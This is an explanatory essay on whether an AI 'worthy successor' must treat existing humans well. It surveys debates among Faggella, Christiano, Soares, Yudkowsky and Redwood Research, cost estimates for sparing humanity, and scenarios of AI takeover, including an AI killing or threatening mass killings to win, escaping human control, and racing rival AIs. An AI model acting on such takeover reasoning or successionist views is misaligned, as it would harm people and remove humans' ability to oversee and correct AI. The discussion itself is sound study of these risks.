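# Whether a worthy AI successor must treat existing humans well

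## What is a worthy successor, and what would treating humans well involve?

A successor is an artificial intelligence, or a civilization of them, that takes over from humanity by gaining the power to decide the long-run future, including what happens to the Earth, to the resources beyond it and to whoever lives then. A successor is worthy if its taking over would be good enough that humans should accept it or even prefer it. Some AI researchers and entrepreneurs think a worthy successor is possible, and a few think building one should be the purpose of AI research. It is much less settled whether an AI could still be worthy if it killed the people alive at the time, or kept them alive without a say in anything.

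Most fear of an AI takeover concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI that is not trying to do what the humans behind it want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to do what the person wanted, even though it was mistaken about what that was. "Misaligned" therefore describes whose wishes an AI is trying to follow, not whether its own aims are good. An AI could ignore human wishes and still pursue something that people would admire if they understood it, so even a misaligned AI can be a candidate for worthy successor.

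### Faggella's definition

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, and hosts The Trajectory, a podcast with a series on "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his written definition, under which a worthy successor surpasses all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value".

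Three of those four counts are about power and survival. The moral one comes last, and the word "subsequently" implies that it follows from the others, which is a large step. An AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, the field's standard example of a powerful mind with a pointless goal, could beat humanity on capability, intelligence and survival, but few people would call the result an improvement.

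Much therefore depends on what "moral value" means. It could mean that the entity's own life counts for more than a human life. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explores that idea in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. People usually assume that every human has full moral standing and that nothing can have more. He asks whether some beings might have more, so that their lives would take priority over ours as a human life takes priority over a frog's. The most straightforward of the three routes he describes is to have much more of whatever already gives a being its standing. But "moral value" could also mean the amount of good that an entity brings about, whatever its own life is worth. An entity could have a great deal of either kind of value without much of the other. For example, a machine might do enormous good without having any experiences.

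None of the four counts concerns how the entity treats humans. On TechTarget's podcast, Faggella predicted that humanity would "fade out" not long after artificial general intelligence arrives, and asked whether the fading would be friendly or bad. He doubted that people would have much control over it and hoped for "a nice way of bowing out". Going by these remarks, Faggella would like a successor to treat humans well during the transition, but it could meet his definition without doing so.

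Humanity could fade out without anyone being killed, though. If people stopped having children, the species would end after everyone now alive had lived a full life. Conversely, an AI could kill everyone now alive and later breed new humans from stored cells. The demand for good treatment concerns what happens to existing people, which is separate from what happens to the species.

Faggella's guests do not all share his criteria. In one episode of the series, *Martin Rees*, the British cosmologist accepts humans stepping aside on the condition that their successors are conscious. In another, *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher describes the successor as a wiser civilization powered by AI, which could include humans.

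### How far the idea has spread

The idea is older than the phrase "worthy successor". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts how Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. The fullest account of the symposium is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) by Sigal Samuel, who could attend only if she named nobody but the keynote speakers. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy.

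Faggella told the audience that consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, is a flame, that humanity is the torch now carrying it, and that a better torch may come along. They applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he hoped AI would work out how to merge with humans and then direct both its own evolution and theirs, though only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from one of the major AI companies thought it acceptable for no humans to survive at all. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

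Samuel concludes that this is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list only modestly supports this, since Carson was on it too, and she herself expects the average person to find the group's answers repugnant. But the list does show that the idea circulates among people who build AI systems.

A milder proposal has since caused more argument inside the industry. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes "true successionism", in which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which humans put their own interests first and let aligned AIs take over decisions about the future because they judge that the AIs would serve those interests well. Alexander calls successionism very bad and finds handoverism plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes both, collects the industry's reactions in *Being Against Handoverism*.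 They include an Axios report that top AI executives are pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, disavows the position. An aligned AI with final control over the future would also be a successor, so the question of how it should treat people remains even if alignment succeeds.

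### Christiano's good successor

In 2018 Christiano asked the narrower question of when it would be good for an unaligned AI to flourish on its own terms. He thought a universe full of AI could turn out well either because the AIs do what humans want, or because they do what they themselves want and that is valuable. He spent most of his time on the first possibility and considered the second a plausible plan B. If forced to guess, he would have said that plan B recovers about 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but he thought more reflection could change that estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

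Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. Score extinction at 0 and the aligned future at V. The gamble is then worth 0.9V, and a good successor has to be worth more than that. (The zero is open to dispute. If other intelligent life would eventually have made something of this part of the universe, an expanding AI with worthless aims destroys that prospect too, and comes out below extinction.)

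He focused mostly on what a successor would do with the rest of the universe and set aside how it would treat people on Earth. Counting those people changes the comparison between the gamble and giving control to an AI that will kill everyone. The gamble has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, which is an expected 800 million deaths, while the AI would kill all eight billion or so people alive. Someone who gives these deaths separate weight may find that no such AI could pass, though the difference hardly matters if the deaths count only as a small subtraction from V.

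Christiano thinks much of the enthusiasm for AI descendants confuses being a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake) with having preferences that it would be good to fulfil. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, a commentary on his argument, compares AIs to animals. Many people think that animals deserve moral consideration because they can suffer or have rich mental lives, but very few conclude that chimpanzees should govern. Similarly, it would be wrong to torment a paperclip-making AI that could suffer, but that is no reason to let it control the galaxies.

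Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more in choosing a successor than its experiences do. He also doubts that an AI with odd goals would create much value by accident. If it wanted a great many objects of some kind, and these turned out to be conscious, he would still expect little value, because nobody would be designing them to have good experiences.

An AI that pursues aims humans endorse, but for its own reasons, is not aligned in the narrow sense, because it might carry on if humans asked it to stop. Partly for this reason, Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI to a probable good successor, though he also sketched a test of candidate successors using simulated civilizations. With an aligned AI, people could think for longer and hand over control later if they still wanted to, whereas they may never be able to reverse a handover to an independent AI.

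### From killing to sharing power

People who agree that a successor should treat humans well may have quite different outcomes in mind. Here, a successor *spares* humans if it leaves them alive and able to survive, and *supports* them if it uses resources so that they live well by their own standards.

In the worst case, the successor kills everyone, which it could do without malice. An AI that cares only about paperclips might reason that a species which built one superintelligence could build a rival, and that killing all humans would take fewer resources than watching them for millennia.

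A successor might instead kill people and keep records of them, for example by scanning every brain in complete detail, storing the scans and letting the bodies die. Philosophers disagree about whether running such a scan would bring the person back, but a scan that nobody runs seems to be only a very detailed record. The company researcher at the New York gathering was satisfied with much less. He told Samuel that the human spirit would in some sense live on because the AIs had been trained on human text.

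An AI could also confine humans, sparing them only in the sense of keeping them alive. If its only goal concerning humans was that the species continue, the most efficient approach might be to keep people unconscious in self-sustaining containers scattered through space.

Further up, people live well but hold no power. The standard example is the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where humans live long, healthy and free lives alongside vastly superior machines called Minds. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether readers wouldn't rather have the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around to "usurp the role of main character". Humans in the Culture are fully supported but also sidelined, which means they are alive, and perhaps comfortable, without a real say over their own future or the wider one.

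At the top, humans share power. Forethought, a research organization, describes a possible deal in which the surrounding region of space is run according to current values while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Living people would share power under this deal if they made the decisions for the nearby region. If AIs ran it on their behalf according to the values of some past year, their position would be closer to that of humans in the Culture.

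These steps rank outcomes by how much humans keep, but keeping more is not always better. Someone could reasonably prefer a quick death to permanent confinement, particularly if they would be awake for it. A single successor could also put different people on different steps. Under the biologist's merger, a chosen few would become part of the new order and the rest would not survive, so describing this as "humanity survives" would hide what happened to nearly everyone.

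### Condition, weight or evidence

The claim that a worthy successor must treat humans well can mean three things. It could mean that good treatment is a necessary condition, so a successor that kills people is unworthy whatever else is good about it. It could mean that good treatment is one good among others, so a bad enough record counts heavily against a successor, but a good enough future could make up for it. Or it could mean that conduct towards humans is evidence of a successor's values, because an AI that kills people who are in its power probably has values that will lead it to act badly in other situations.

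The economist Robin Hanson proposes criteria that can be weighed against each other. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AIs are literally humanity's descendants in the Darwinian sense, because they inherit human culture. He writes that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of one's features, most need one's support, "least hurt other descendants" and seem most likely to spread. Human children are also descendants, so an AI that killed them would do badly on the third criterion, but under this list it could make up for that on the other three.

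Two imaginary cases show how the readings differ. In the first, an AI kills everyone, and we know for certain that the civilization it then builds is magnificent. This AI fails the necessary condition. On the weighing view, whether it is a worthy successor depends on how magnificent the civilization is. If the killing matters only as evidence, it no longer matters, because we already know the fact it would have helped us guess. In the second case, an AI looks after everyone, but only because its builders locked in a rule that it would drop if it could. This AI meets the necessary condition for as long as the lock holds, and on the weighing view it gets full credit for the lives it supports, but its conduct is very weak evidence of good values.

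Advocates of the strict condition can accept that treating humans well is not sufficient for being a worthy successor, since an AI could keep eight billion people in comfort on Earth and fill the rest of the galaxy with misery. But they must say how well a successor has to treat humans, because a rule against killing is much easier to defend than a rule that humans must always share power.

### Choosing a successor and judging one

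People deciding whether to build a successor and give it control still have alternatives. They could try to build an aligned AI under human direction, wait, or build nothing of the kind. Mowshowitz holds that not building superintelligence is the only option he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one. Christiano's gamble is relevant to this decision because it compares one choice with another. The decision also has to rest on tests and predictions, because people can't observe how an AI will treat them once they are unable to stop it until it is too late to act on what they learn.

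How to regard a successor that already exists is a different question from whether to build one. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes a reporter asking the AI researcher Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, which is a question of the first kind. A person might say yes and still oppose building such AIs, since someone can accept either of two outcomes while strongly preferring one. Finding some consolation in a civilization that outlasts us is also far from having a reason to bring it about.

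A country founded by slaughtering the people who already lived there may, centuries later, be a decent place whose citizens' lives are plainly worth living. One can think the conquest was wrong without wishing those citizens had never existed. Similarly, AIs created a thousand years after a murderous takeover would have killed nobody, and calling the takeover unworthy would not settle how much their lives were worth or what anyone owed them.

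## How little would it cost an AI to spare or support humanity?

How harshly to judge a successor that killed everyone depends partly on what it would have given up by sparing them. A decent civilization might agonize over keeping humans alive if that meant losing half of everything it could ever achieve, but losing a billionth would be a very weak excuse for killing them. The relevant quantity is the cost share, the fraction of all the resources a successor could use that it gives up by sparing or supporting humans.

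### Light and power

In the simplest estimate, the successor takes all of the Sun's energy except the sunlight that normally reaches Earth. An advanced civilization might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere or a swarm of orbiting solar collectors. Earth would then freeze unless there were a gap to let sunlight through.

The size of the gap follows from geometry. Sunlight spreads out evenly, so at Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area πR². The fraction of sunlight that hits Earth is therefore πR² / 4πd², which simplifies to (R / 2d)². Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres, so R / 2d is roughly 0.0000213, and squaring that gives 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion. (Whether an AI would pay so little is a separate question: Yudkowsky, who uses the same figure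 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.)

The gap would also take some engineering. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers two of the difficulties. Collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than Earth does, so it is awkward to keep a gap lined up with Earth. The collectors also give off infrared heat, which would cook the planet unless the builders aimed it elsewhere.

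Humans could live on much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun's output is about 4×10²⁶ watts (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). A successor that moved everyone into built habitats and supplied only those 800 gigawatts would give up two parts in a million billion of that output. This is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

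That minimum is unrealistically low because it leaves nothing for growing food or keeping warm, but there is a lot of room to be more generous. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. Giving people a hundred times that would take three parts in a trillion of the Sun's output, still about 150 times less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Supporting humans lavishly would therefore take hardly more energy than sparing them. The successor would give up more energy by letting them keep the Earth, which people would need if they could not live well by their own standards anywhere else.

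Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* ranks the options in the same order, with preserving Earth taking the most resources, keeping people alive in shelters taking less, and keeping them only as uploads (scanned brains that run as software) taking the least. Redwood, an AI safety group, guesses that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of a successor's resources, and uploads perhaps a trillionth. It counts an upload as survival only if the person agrees to it, or would on reflection.

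Most of these figures are shares of one star's output, but a successor that can travel between stars would have far more than one. Ord estimates that everything a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect emits 4×10⁴⁶ watts of starlight, about 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. At a tenth of the speed of light, the reachable volume is a thousand times smaller, but its starlight would still be about 10¹⁷ times the Sun's output. In the long run, such a successor could leave the entire solar system to humans and give up only a tiny share of its energy, though doing so might slow its start.

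### What a delay costs

An AI that takes over will probably start on Earth, among the people it might spare. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn matter into space probes. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly thinks that the by-products of very rapid industrialization, which would wreck the climate, are a more plausible danger to humans than a Dyson sphere. To protect people, the AI would have to build more slowly at first, or build somewhere else.

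A slower start loses resources permanently because the expansion of space is accelerating. Nothing launched from here can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which is now 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast, by 3 / 16.5 billion a year, or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. Out of some 20 billion galaxies, about three become unreachable each year. Scaling Ord's rounded figure gives the loss from longer or shorter delays.

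| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| One week | 1 part in 260 billion |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Ten years | 1 part in 500 million |
| One million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

The shares stay nearly the same for spacecraft speeds from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. But they depend on the standard model of cosmology, and would need recalculating if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating.

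The length of the delay is much harder to estimate than the loss from a delay of a given length. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He thinks the delay would be hours or days if AI progress were far more sudden, which he finds implausible. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and expects it to account for the largest part of the total loss. None of these figures comes from a model of how an AI economy would grow. But they would have to be badly wrong for the loss to be significant, since even a ten-year delay would reduce the AI's eventual resources by only one part in 500 million.

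Christiano estimates that, overall, killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, an AI would lose the same share through a delay of between five years and about two days. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and on honouring gods that he and his readers are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would be equivalent to humanity giving up about $1,700 a year, and a year's delay about $20,000.

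Soares adds that living things are fuel, which gives an AI another reason for haste. He recalls, though he says he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning everything alive would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. The fuel could help an AI still on Earth, but only by getting it into space slightly sooner. Christiano calls that gain a rounding error compared with the delay from protecting Earth.

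A tiny share of the universe can still contain an enormous number of stars. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so even on the lower figure a month's delay forfeits about 17 billion stars, or two for every person alive. He argues that for most purposes the proportion is what matters, because waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the eventual outcome by even one part in 5 billion. A careful successor might therefore choose to wait for reasons of its own, such as designing better spacecraft, and it could then protect humans in the meantime without any additional loss.

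All of this assumes the successor is patient and has no special use for Earth. An AI that cared 5% less about its achievements for each year they were postponed would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4%, some 250 million times the physical loss. Redwood Research adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less to gain from the distant future, and more likely to accept a deal with humans. Christiano also mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. The size of the universe would not help humans then, because no other planet would satisfy the AI.

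### Keeping humans from becoming a threat

Making sure that humans never build a rival AI would also take resources. Soares argues that killing them would be easier, because clever people would try to evade any monitoring.

A commenter on his post replies that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much energy compared with what the person's own body uses. The guards could also run the habitat, with the same technology used everywhere else in that society. If the guards used a hundred times as much power as the bodies of the people they watched, the total would be 80 trillion watts, or two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that an AI with a strong enough lead could both protect humanity and guard against it using a fraction of the resources it had set aside for humans anyway.

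Soares may well be right that killing is easier, but it would save very little. The possibility that the guards fail matters more. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. If "serious trouble" meant losing everything, though, a one-in-a-billion chance would be an expected loss of a billionth, five times the loss from a year's delay. The chance would have to be considerably lower than that to be negligible beside the successor's other losses. That seems achievable for an AI that has spread to thousands of star systems, since no rebellion on Earth could take back more than a tiny fraction of what it holds.

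### When sparing humans is expensive

The low estimates assume the AI has already taken over. During a takeover, the AI may have only a few data centres and no solar collectors in space, while humans still control the power supply and the armies. At that stage, it could lose its chance of getting anything at all.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of taking over if it avoids killing people and a 91% chance if it kills most of them. By avoiding the killing, it loses an expected 1% of everything it hopes to gain, which is 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. The delay would be the larger loss only if the difference in its chances were below one in 60 billion.

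Christiano thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. The AI might also threaten mass killings to make humans back down, then carry them out. Redwood Research likewise expects a takeover to kill more people if the AIs are less powerful, and notes that failed attempts could be deadly too. But killing can also be bad strategy, for example if the AI needs human allies for a while. The group roughly guesses that, if humanity doesn't go extinct through industrial expansion, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people in expectation. This is an average over very different cases, since the group thinks a takeover could kill almost nobody or a majority.

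Sparing humans can also require a large sacrifice if several AIs are fighting or racing one another. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He argues that if every AI starts expanding a few days late, they collectively lose a few days' worth of distant galaxies, but if only one starts late, its rivals may take most of what it would have had.

For example, suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double in size every week, and each will end up with a share of the reachable universe proportional to its industry's size when they finish dividing it. If neither pauses, each gets half. If one pauses for a week to keep Earth livable, its industry stays half the size of its rival's, and it ends up with a third. That AI loses a sixth of the reachable universe, but society as a whole loses at most one part in 260 billion, and possibly nothing,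 because the rival kept expanding.

If both AIs pause for the same week, they still get half the resources each and share the tiny loss from the delay. An AI therefore loses a lot only if it has to pause alone, and rivals able to make binding agreements could avoid that loss. Redwood Research accordingly treats an industrial race as a threat to humans only if the AIs fail to coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by sparing people. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If so, a few days' head start would matter only briefly, and the winner would soon be able to spare any humans still alive while again giving up very little.

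## Would slight concern for humans be enough to keep them alive and well?

Keeping humans alive would take so little of a successor's resources that even a faint wish for them to survive might be enough. The AI would spare humans if it were willing to give up a larger share of its resources than their survival requires. Christiano estimates the required share at between a billionth and a trillionth once the AI is firmly in control. An AI willing to give up a millionth would therefore spare humans even if the required share were hundreds of times higher than he estimates.

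Both sides accept much of this. If *w* is zero, the AI uses the resources for something else and people die, however small *c* is. Soares also accepts that an AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to existing weaker beings, in exactly the right way, would give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to care even that much and how often slight concern would be of the right kind.

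*w* is a net figure because an AI could also have faint preferences that count against human survival. Christiano points out that when keeping humans alive takes so few resources, even a tiny preference in either direction matters more than the resources. For example, an AI might mildly prefer to fill the Earth with some other intelligent life. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, replies that an AI could wreck the Earth for such a purpose and still keep humans alive elsewhere using very few resources.

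### A small share or a small amount?

The rule treats *w* as a share of everything the AI has. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks this assumes too much. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples, unless they get tired of peaches or like variety. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about humans might compare them with what it could do with one more galaxy and prefer the galaxy every time, even though it already has billions of others.

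An AI with slight concern for humans might delay its expansion only briefly to keep them alive, as an example from another reader of Redwood Research's notes unintentionally shows. He imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. If it killed everyone, it would lose eight billion units, as much as it would gain from eight million stars. He concludes that this AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. On the lower estimate of how many stars are within reach, however, a month's delay loses about 17 billion of them, so this AI would wait only about twenty minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each human life at more than two stars.

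Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and that he would call the fruit example a slight preference instead. This leaves open which of the two an AI would have. He agrees that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour humans, who merely happened to be using the matter first. But he says people often aren't like that, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thinks caring in proportion suits humans, and minds made of several parts that bargain with each other, but not an AI trained simply to maximize a reward.

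I don't see a way to settle from general principles whether slight concern would be enough, so the argument needs a stronger premise than "the AI will probably care a little." Either the AI's concern has to grow with its wealth, or it needs something like a rule against killing that applies regardless of how many stars are at stake.

### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano made his argument in 2023, in comments on two of Soares's essays. He used "kindness" to mean caring whether existing weak beings get what they want. People who are kind to cows in this sense want the actual cows to get what they want, rather than wanting the world to contain ideal cow-shaped objects. He was interested only in tiny amounts of kindness, enough for a trivial effort to help a weaker species but too little for any real sacrifice.

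The argument also relies on how minds form. Christiano expects most minds to have messy preferences with many parts, and thinks more parts mean more chances for one of them to be kind. Suppose an AI's values come from 1,000 separate influences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing some kindness. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the influences had equal weight, a single kind one would direct a thousandth of the AI's resources, which is a million times a billionth. The 63% figure assumes the influences are independent. If they all came from the same training process and tended to succeed or fail together, the chance could be as low as one in a thousand.

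He also argues that evolution and training would do little to remove such slight kindness, because it hardly affects how well a creature or an AI performs. Whether a mind has any would then depend on accidents of its development.

The only advanced minds anyone has observed are human, and Christiano thinks humans collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to what weak beings want. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. That would make the AI at least a million times less kind than humans, and he was surprised that they were so sure of this.

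One worry about learning from a single case is that any species might assume its own quirks are common. Christiano answers that this would be a good objection if humans had noticed that they like art and concluded that AIs would too. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind, whether or not the species itself is kind, so people didn't pick the question because of how humans turned out.

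The figure of a millionth covers all weak beings, though, and Christiano notes that cows get only a small part of it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that hardly anyone spares the sugar it would take to keep the nearest anthill well fed. So humans can be kind overall while giving most species nothing. If keeping humans alive and well took a billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI devoted a millionth to weaker beings, humans would need at least a thousandth of that millionth. They seem likely to get it if they are the main weaker beings the AI deals with, and much less likely to if it gives equal weight to every animal on Earth.

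### Does training make kindness more or less likely?

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, if that care has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its values. Christiano replies that humans ended up kind even though evolution made no attempt to align them with anything. An AI could still be kind even if people can't choose its values, but they couldn't count on it.

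As Christiano summarizes it, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a long series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, and they weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. They used empathy to predict each other, and later they had religions that told them to be good. Aliens might go through something similar, with perhaps a 5% chance of turning out nice, but AIs trained by current methods would not.

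Christiano thinks a long list of accidents instead makes kindness in other minds more likely. If human kindness had a single cause, humans might be a rare exception. But if ten factors each added a little, other minds would probably have some contributing factors of their own, and the differences would tend to average out. He adds that training also pushes AIs towards kindness, because developers train them to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and because being kind to humans is a very good strategy during training. AIs trained this way could argue just as plausibly that evolved creatures would never be kind.

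Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were fairly stupid, and might have removed that kindness if it had kept optimizing humans as they became smarter. AI developers do keep training AI systems as the systems become smarter. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness made an AI do worse in training, though he agrees that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it.

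Good behaviour by today's AIs can't settle whether they care about humans, because it might come from kindness or from something else that leads to the same behaviour in training. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. Its values might produce humane behaviour when its options are limited and quite different behaviour when it can reshape the world. They also doubt that an AI would pick up small preferences from whatever ideas appear in its training data. They suspect that this tendency is a human quirk connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

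A more recent version of Christiano's argument compares humanity to an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want that civilization to go extinct, and training on human writing might give AIs a similar attitude toward people. A critic replied that humans have a bad record with other species, so it's unclear why AIs that learn from humans would do better. That record is poor when protecting other creatures gets in the way of something people want, but it is weaker evidence of what people would do if protection cost them a billionth of their income.

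### The billionaire and his $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the solar system's size is not enough reason to expect an AI to leave Earth alone. He compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault to hand over $77 just because he has $170 billion. The AI would have to want to leave Earth its sunlight, just as Arnault would have to want to give away the money.

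Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at about $100 million, which is roughly 0.06% of his $170 billion and over a million times the share that Earth would need. It would therefore have been right to predict that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate. But another reader pointed out that his donations have gone to things like rebuilding Notre-Dame. Giving to causes he has chosen doesn't help a stranger who wants $77.

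Yudkowsky makes a similar point about choosing among causes. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on random things until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion of the far larger number of possible things. The online companion uses the example of a pile of forty-one stones, borrowed from a parable about aliens in the book's fifth chapter. Almost nobody keeps forty-one stones in the house, even though almost anyone easily could.

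Humans are a less arbitrary thing for an AI to care about than a pile of stones, because they built the AI and were living on the planet when it took over. One reader objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which people tend to grant more readily than a gift. Another replied with an imaginary speech in which GPT-100 asks why humans deserve an Earth more than GPT-99 or any other predecessor does. That reply has force if the AI divides its generosity equally among everyone with a claim. But it would take a very large number of claimants, each needing as much as humanity, to use up even a millionth of the AI's resources.

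The comparison shows, as Yudkowsky intended, that even a small sacrifice needs a motive, but it doesn't show that an AI will lack one. He says that the analogy is narrow and that he has separate reasons for thinking an AI won't care. Christiano's argument is about how likely an AI is to have at least a very weak motive, which the comparison leaves open.

### What would a slightly kind AI do?

Soares uses "pseudokindness" for what Christiano calls kindness, because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. An AI could try to satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, but perhaps only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It could judge those preferences by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and these can differ greatly. An AI trying to satisfy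 a baby's preferences would even have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

He also doubts that humans are a good example of pseudokindness. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship, since that is closer to what he values. Similarly, he thinks humans who met a young alien species would be more likely to teach it about friendship than to give it what it wanted.

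This is a problem for the decision rule even if *w* is well above *c*. An AI might be willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans, then notice that the same amount could support edited humans it likes more. It would keep people as they are only if it put some weight on these particular people getting what they want. Christiano's definition of kindness includes that weight, so an AI that is kind in his sense has a reason not to replace them. But a messy mind is less likely to have this narrower kind of concern than to have some preference or other about humans.

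Christiano replies that ordinary people trying to help others don't behave as Soares fears. If the creatures they were trying to help hated the result, most people would try something else. He allows that some utilitarians might help in a way that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but thinks most people would ask first and learn that the recipients didn't want this. He imagines members of a weaker species discussing what humans will do when they arrive. One hopes that humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another is sure that humans will remake their society so thoroughly that they might as well be dead. Christiano thinks the second misunderstands how people usually treat the preferences of others, which involves some respect for their independence.

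Soares worried less about an AI that ignores obvious protests than about one that leads people somewhere terrible by steps they agree to. Teenagers can have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. An AI could give humans that power before they had the wisdom to use it, without doing anything they objected to at the time. Christiano answered that an AI doesn't need to work out what humans would want after ideal reflection to avoid killing them all. That seems right about survival, but it doesn't show that people would still be living well after a thousand years of steps they agreed to.

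Another participant suggested that a helper who isn't sure how to help can always leave the other species alone. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* says AIs trained on human culture might do this because they had learned to respect the boundaries of beings that matter morally. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of any that existed. This also avoids the problem with peaches and apples, because the AI would be following a norm about how to treat others instead of comparing humans with other uses for a galaxy. Respecting boundaries would have to include protecting what people need to live, though, since an AI that took all the sunlight would kill everyone even if it never touched them.

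The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the fullest version of Soares's worry. Suppose an AI comes to value "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that. It might grant every wish, so that humanity dies as soon as somebody wishes for its destruction. It might keep people apart and let them ruin their own lives. It might build people a small world and satisfy their wishes for revenge as well as love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might nudge their development towards something it prefers. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, or put scanned brains in a simulation, where the first few to master it would rule forever.

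Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations rather than predictions. They expect that AI development won't lead to anything like them, and that if it did, the outcome would be stranger. But many of the illustrations leave people alive. Only the unrestricted wishes plainly lead to extinction, although the nematode paradise might leave no room for humans and many people wouldn't count a scan as survival. The list is therefore much better evidence that a slightly concerned AI might fail to support humans than that it would fail to spare them. One participant in the 2023 exchange argued that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep-seated preference that almost any attempt to work out what humans want should reveal it.

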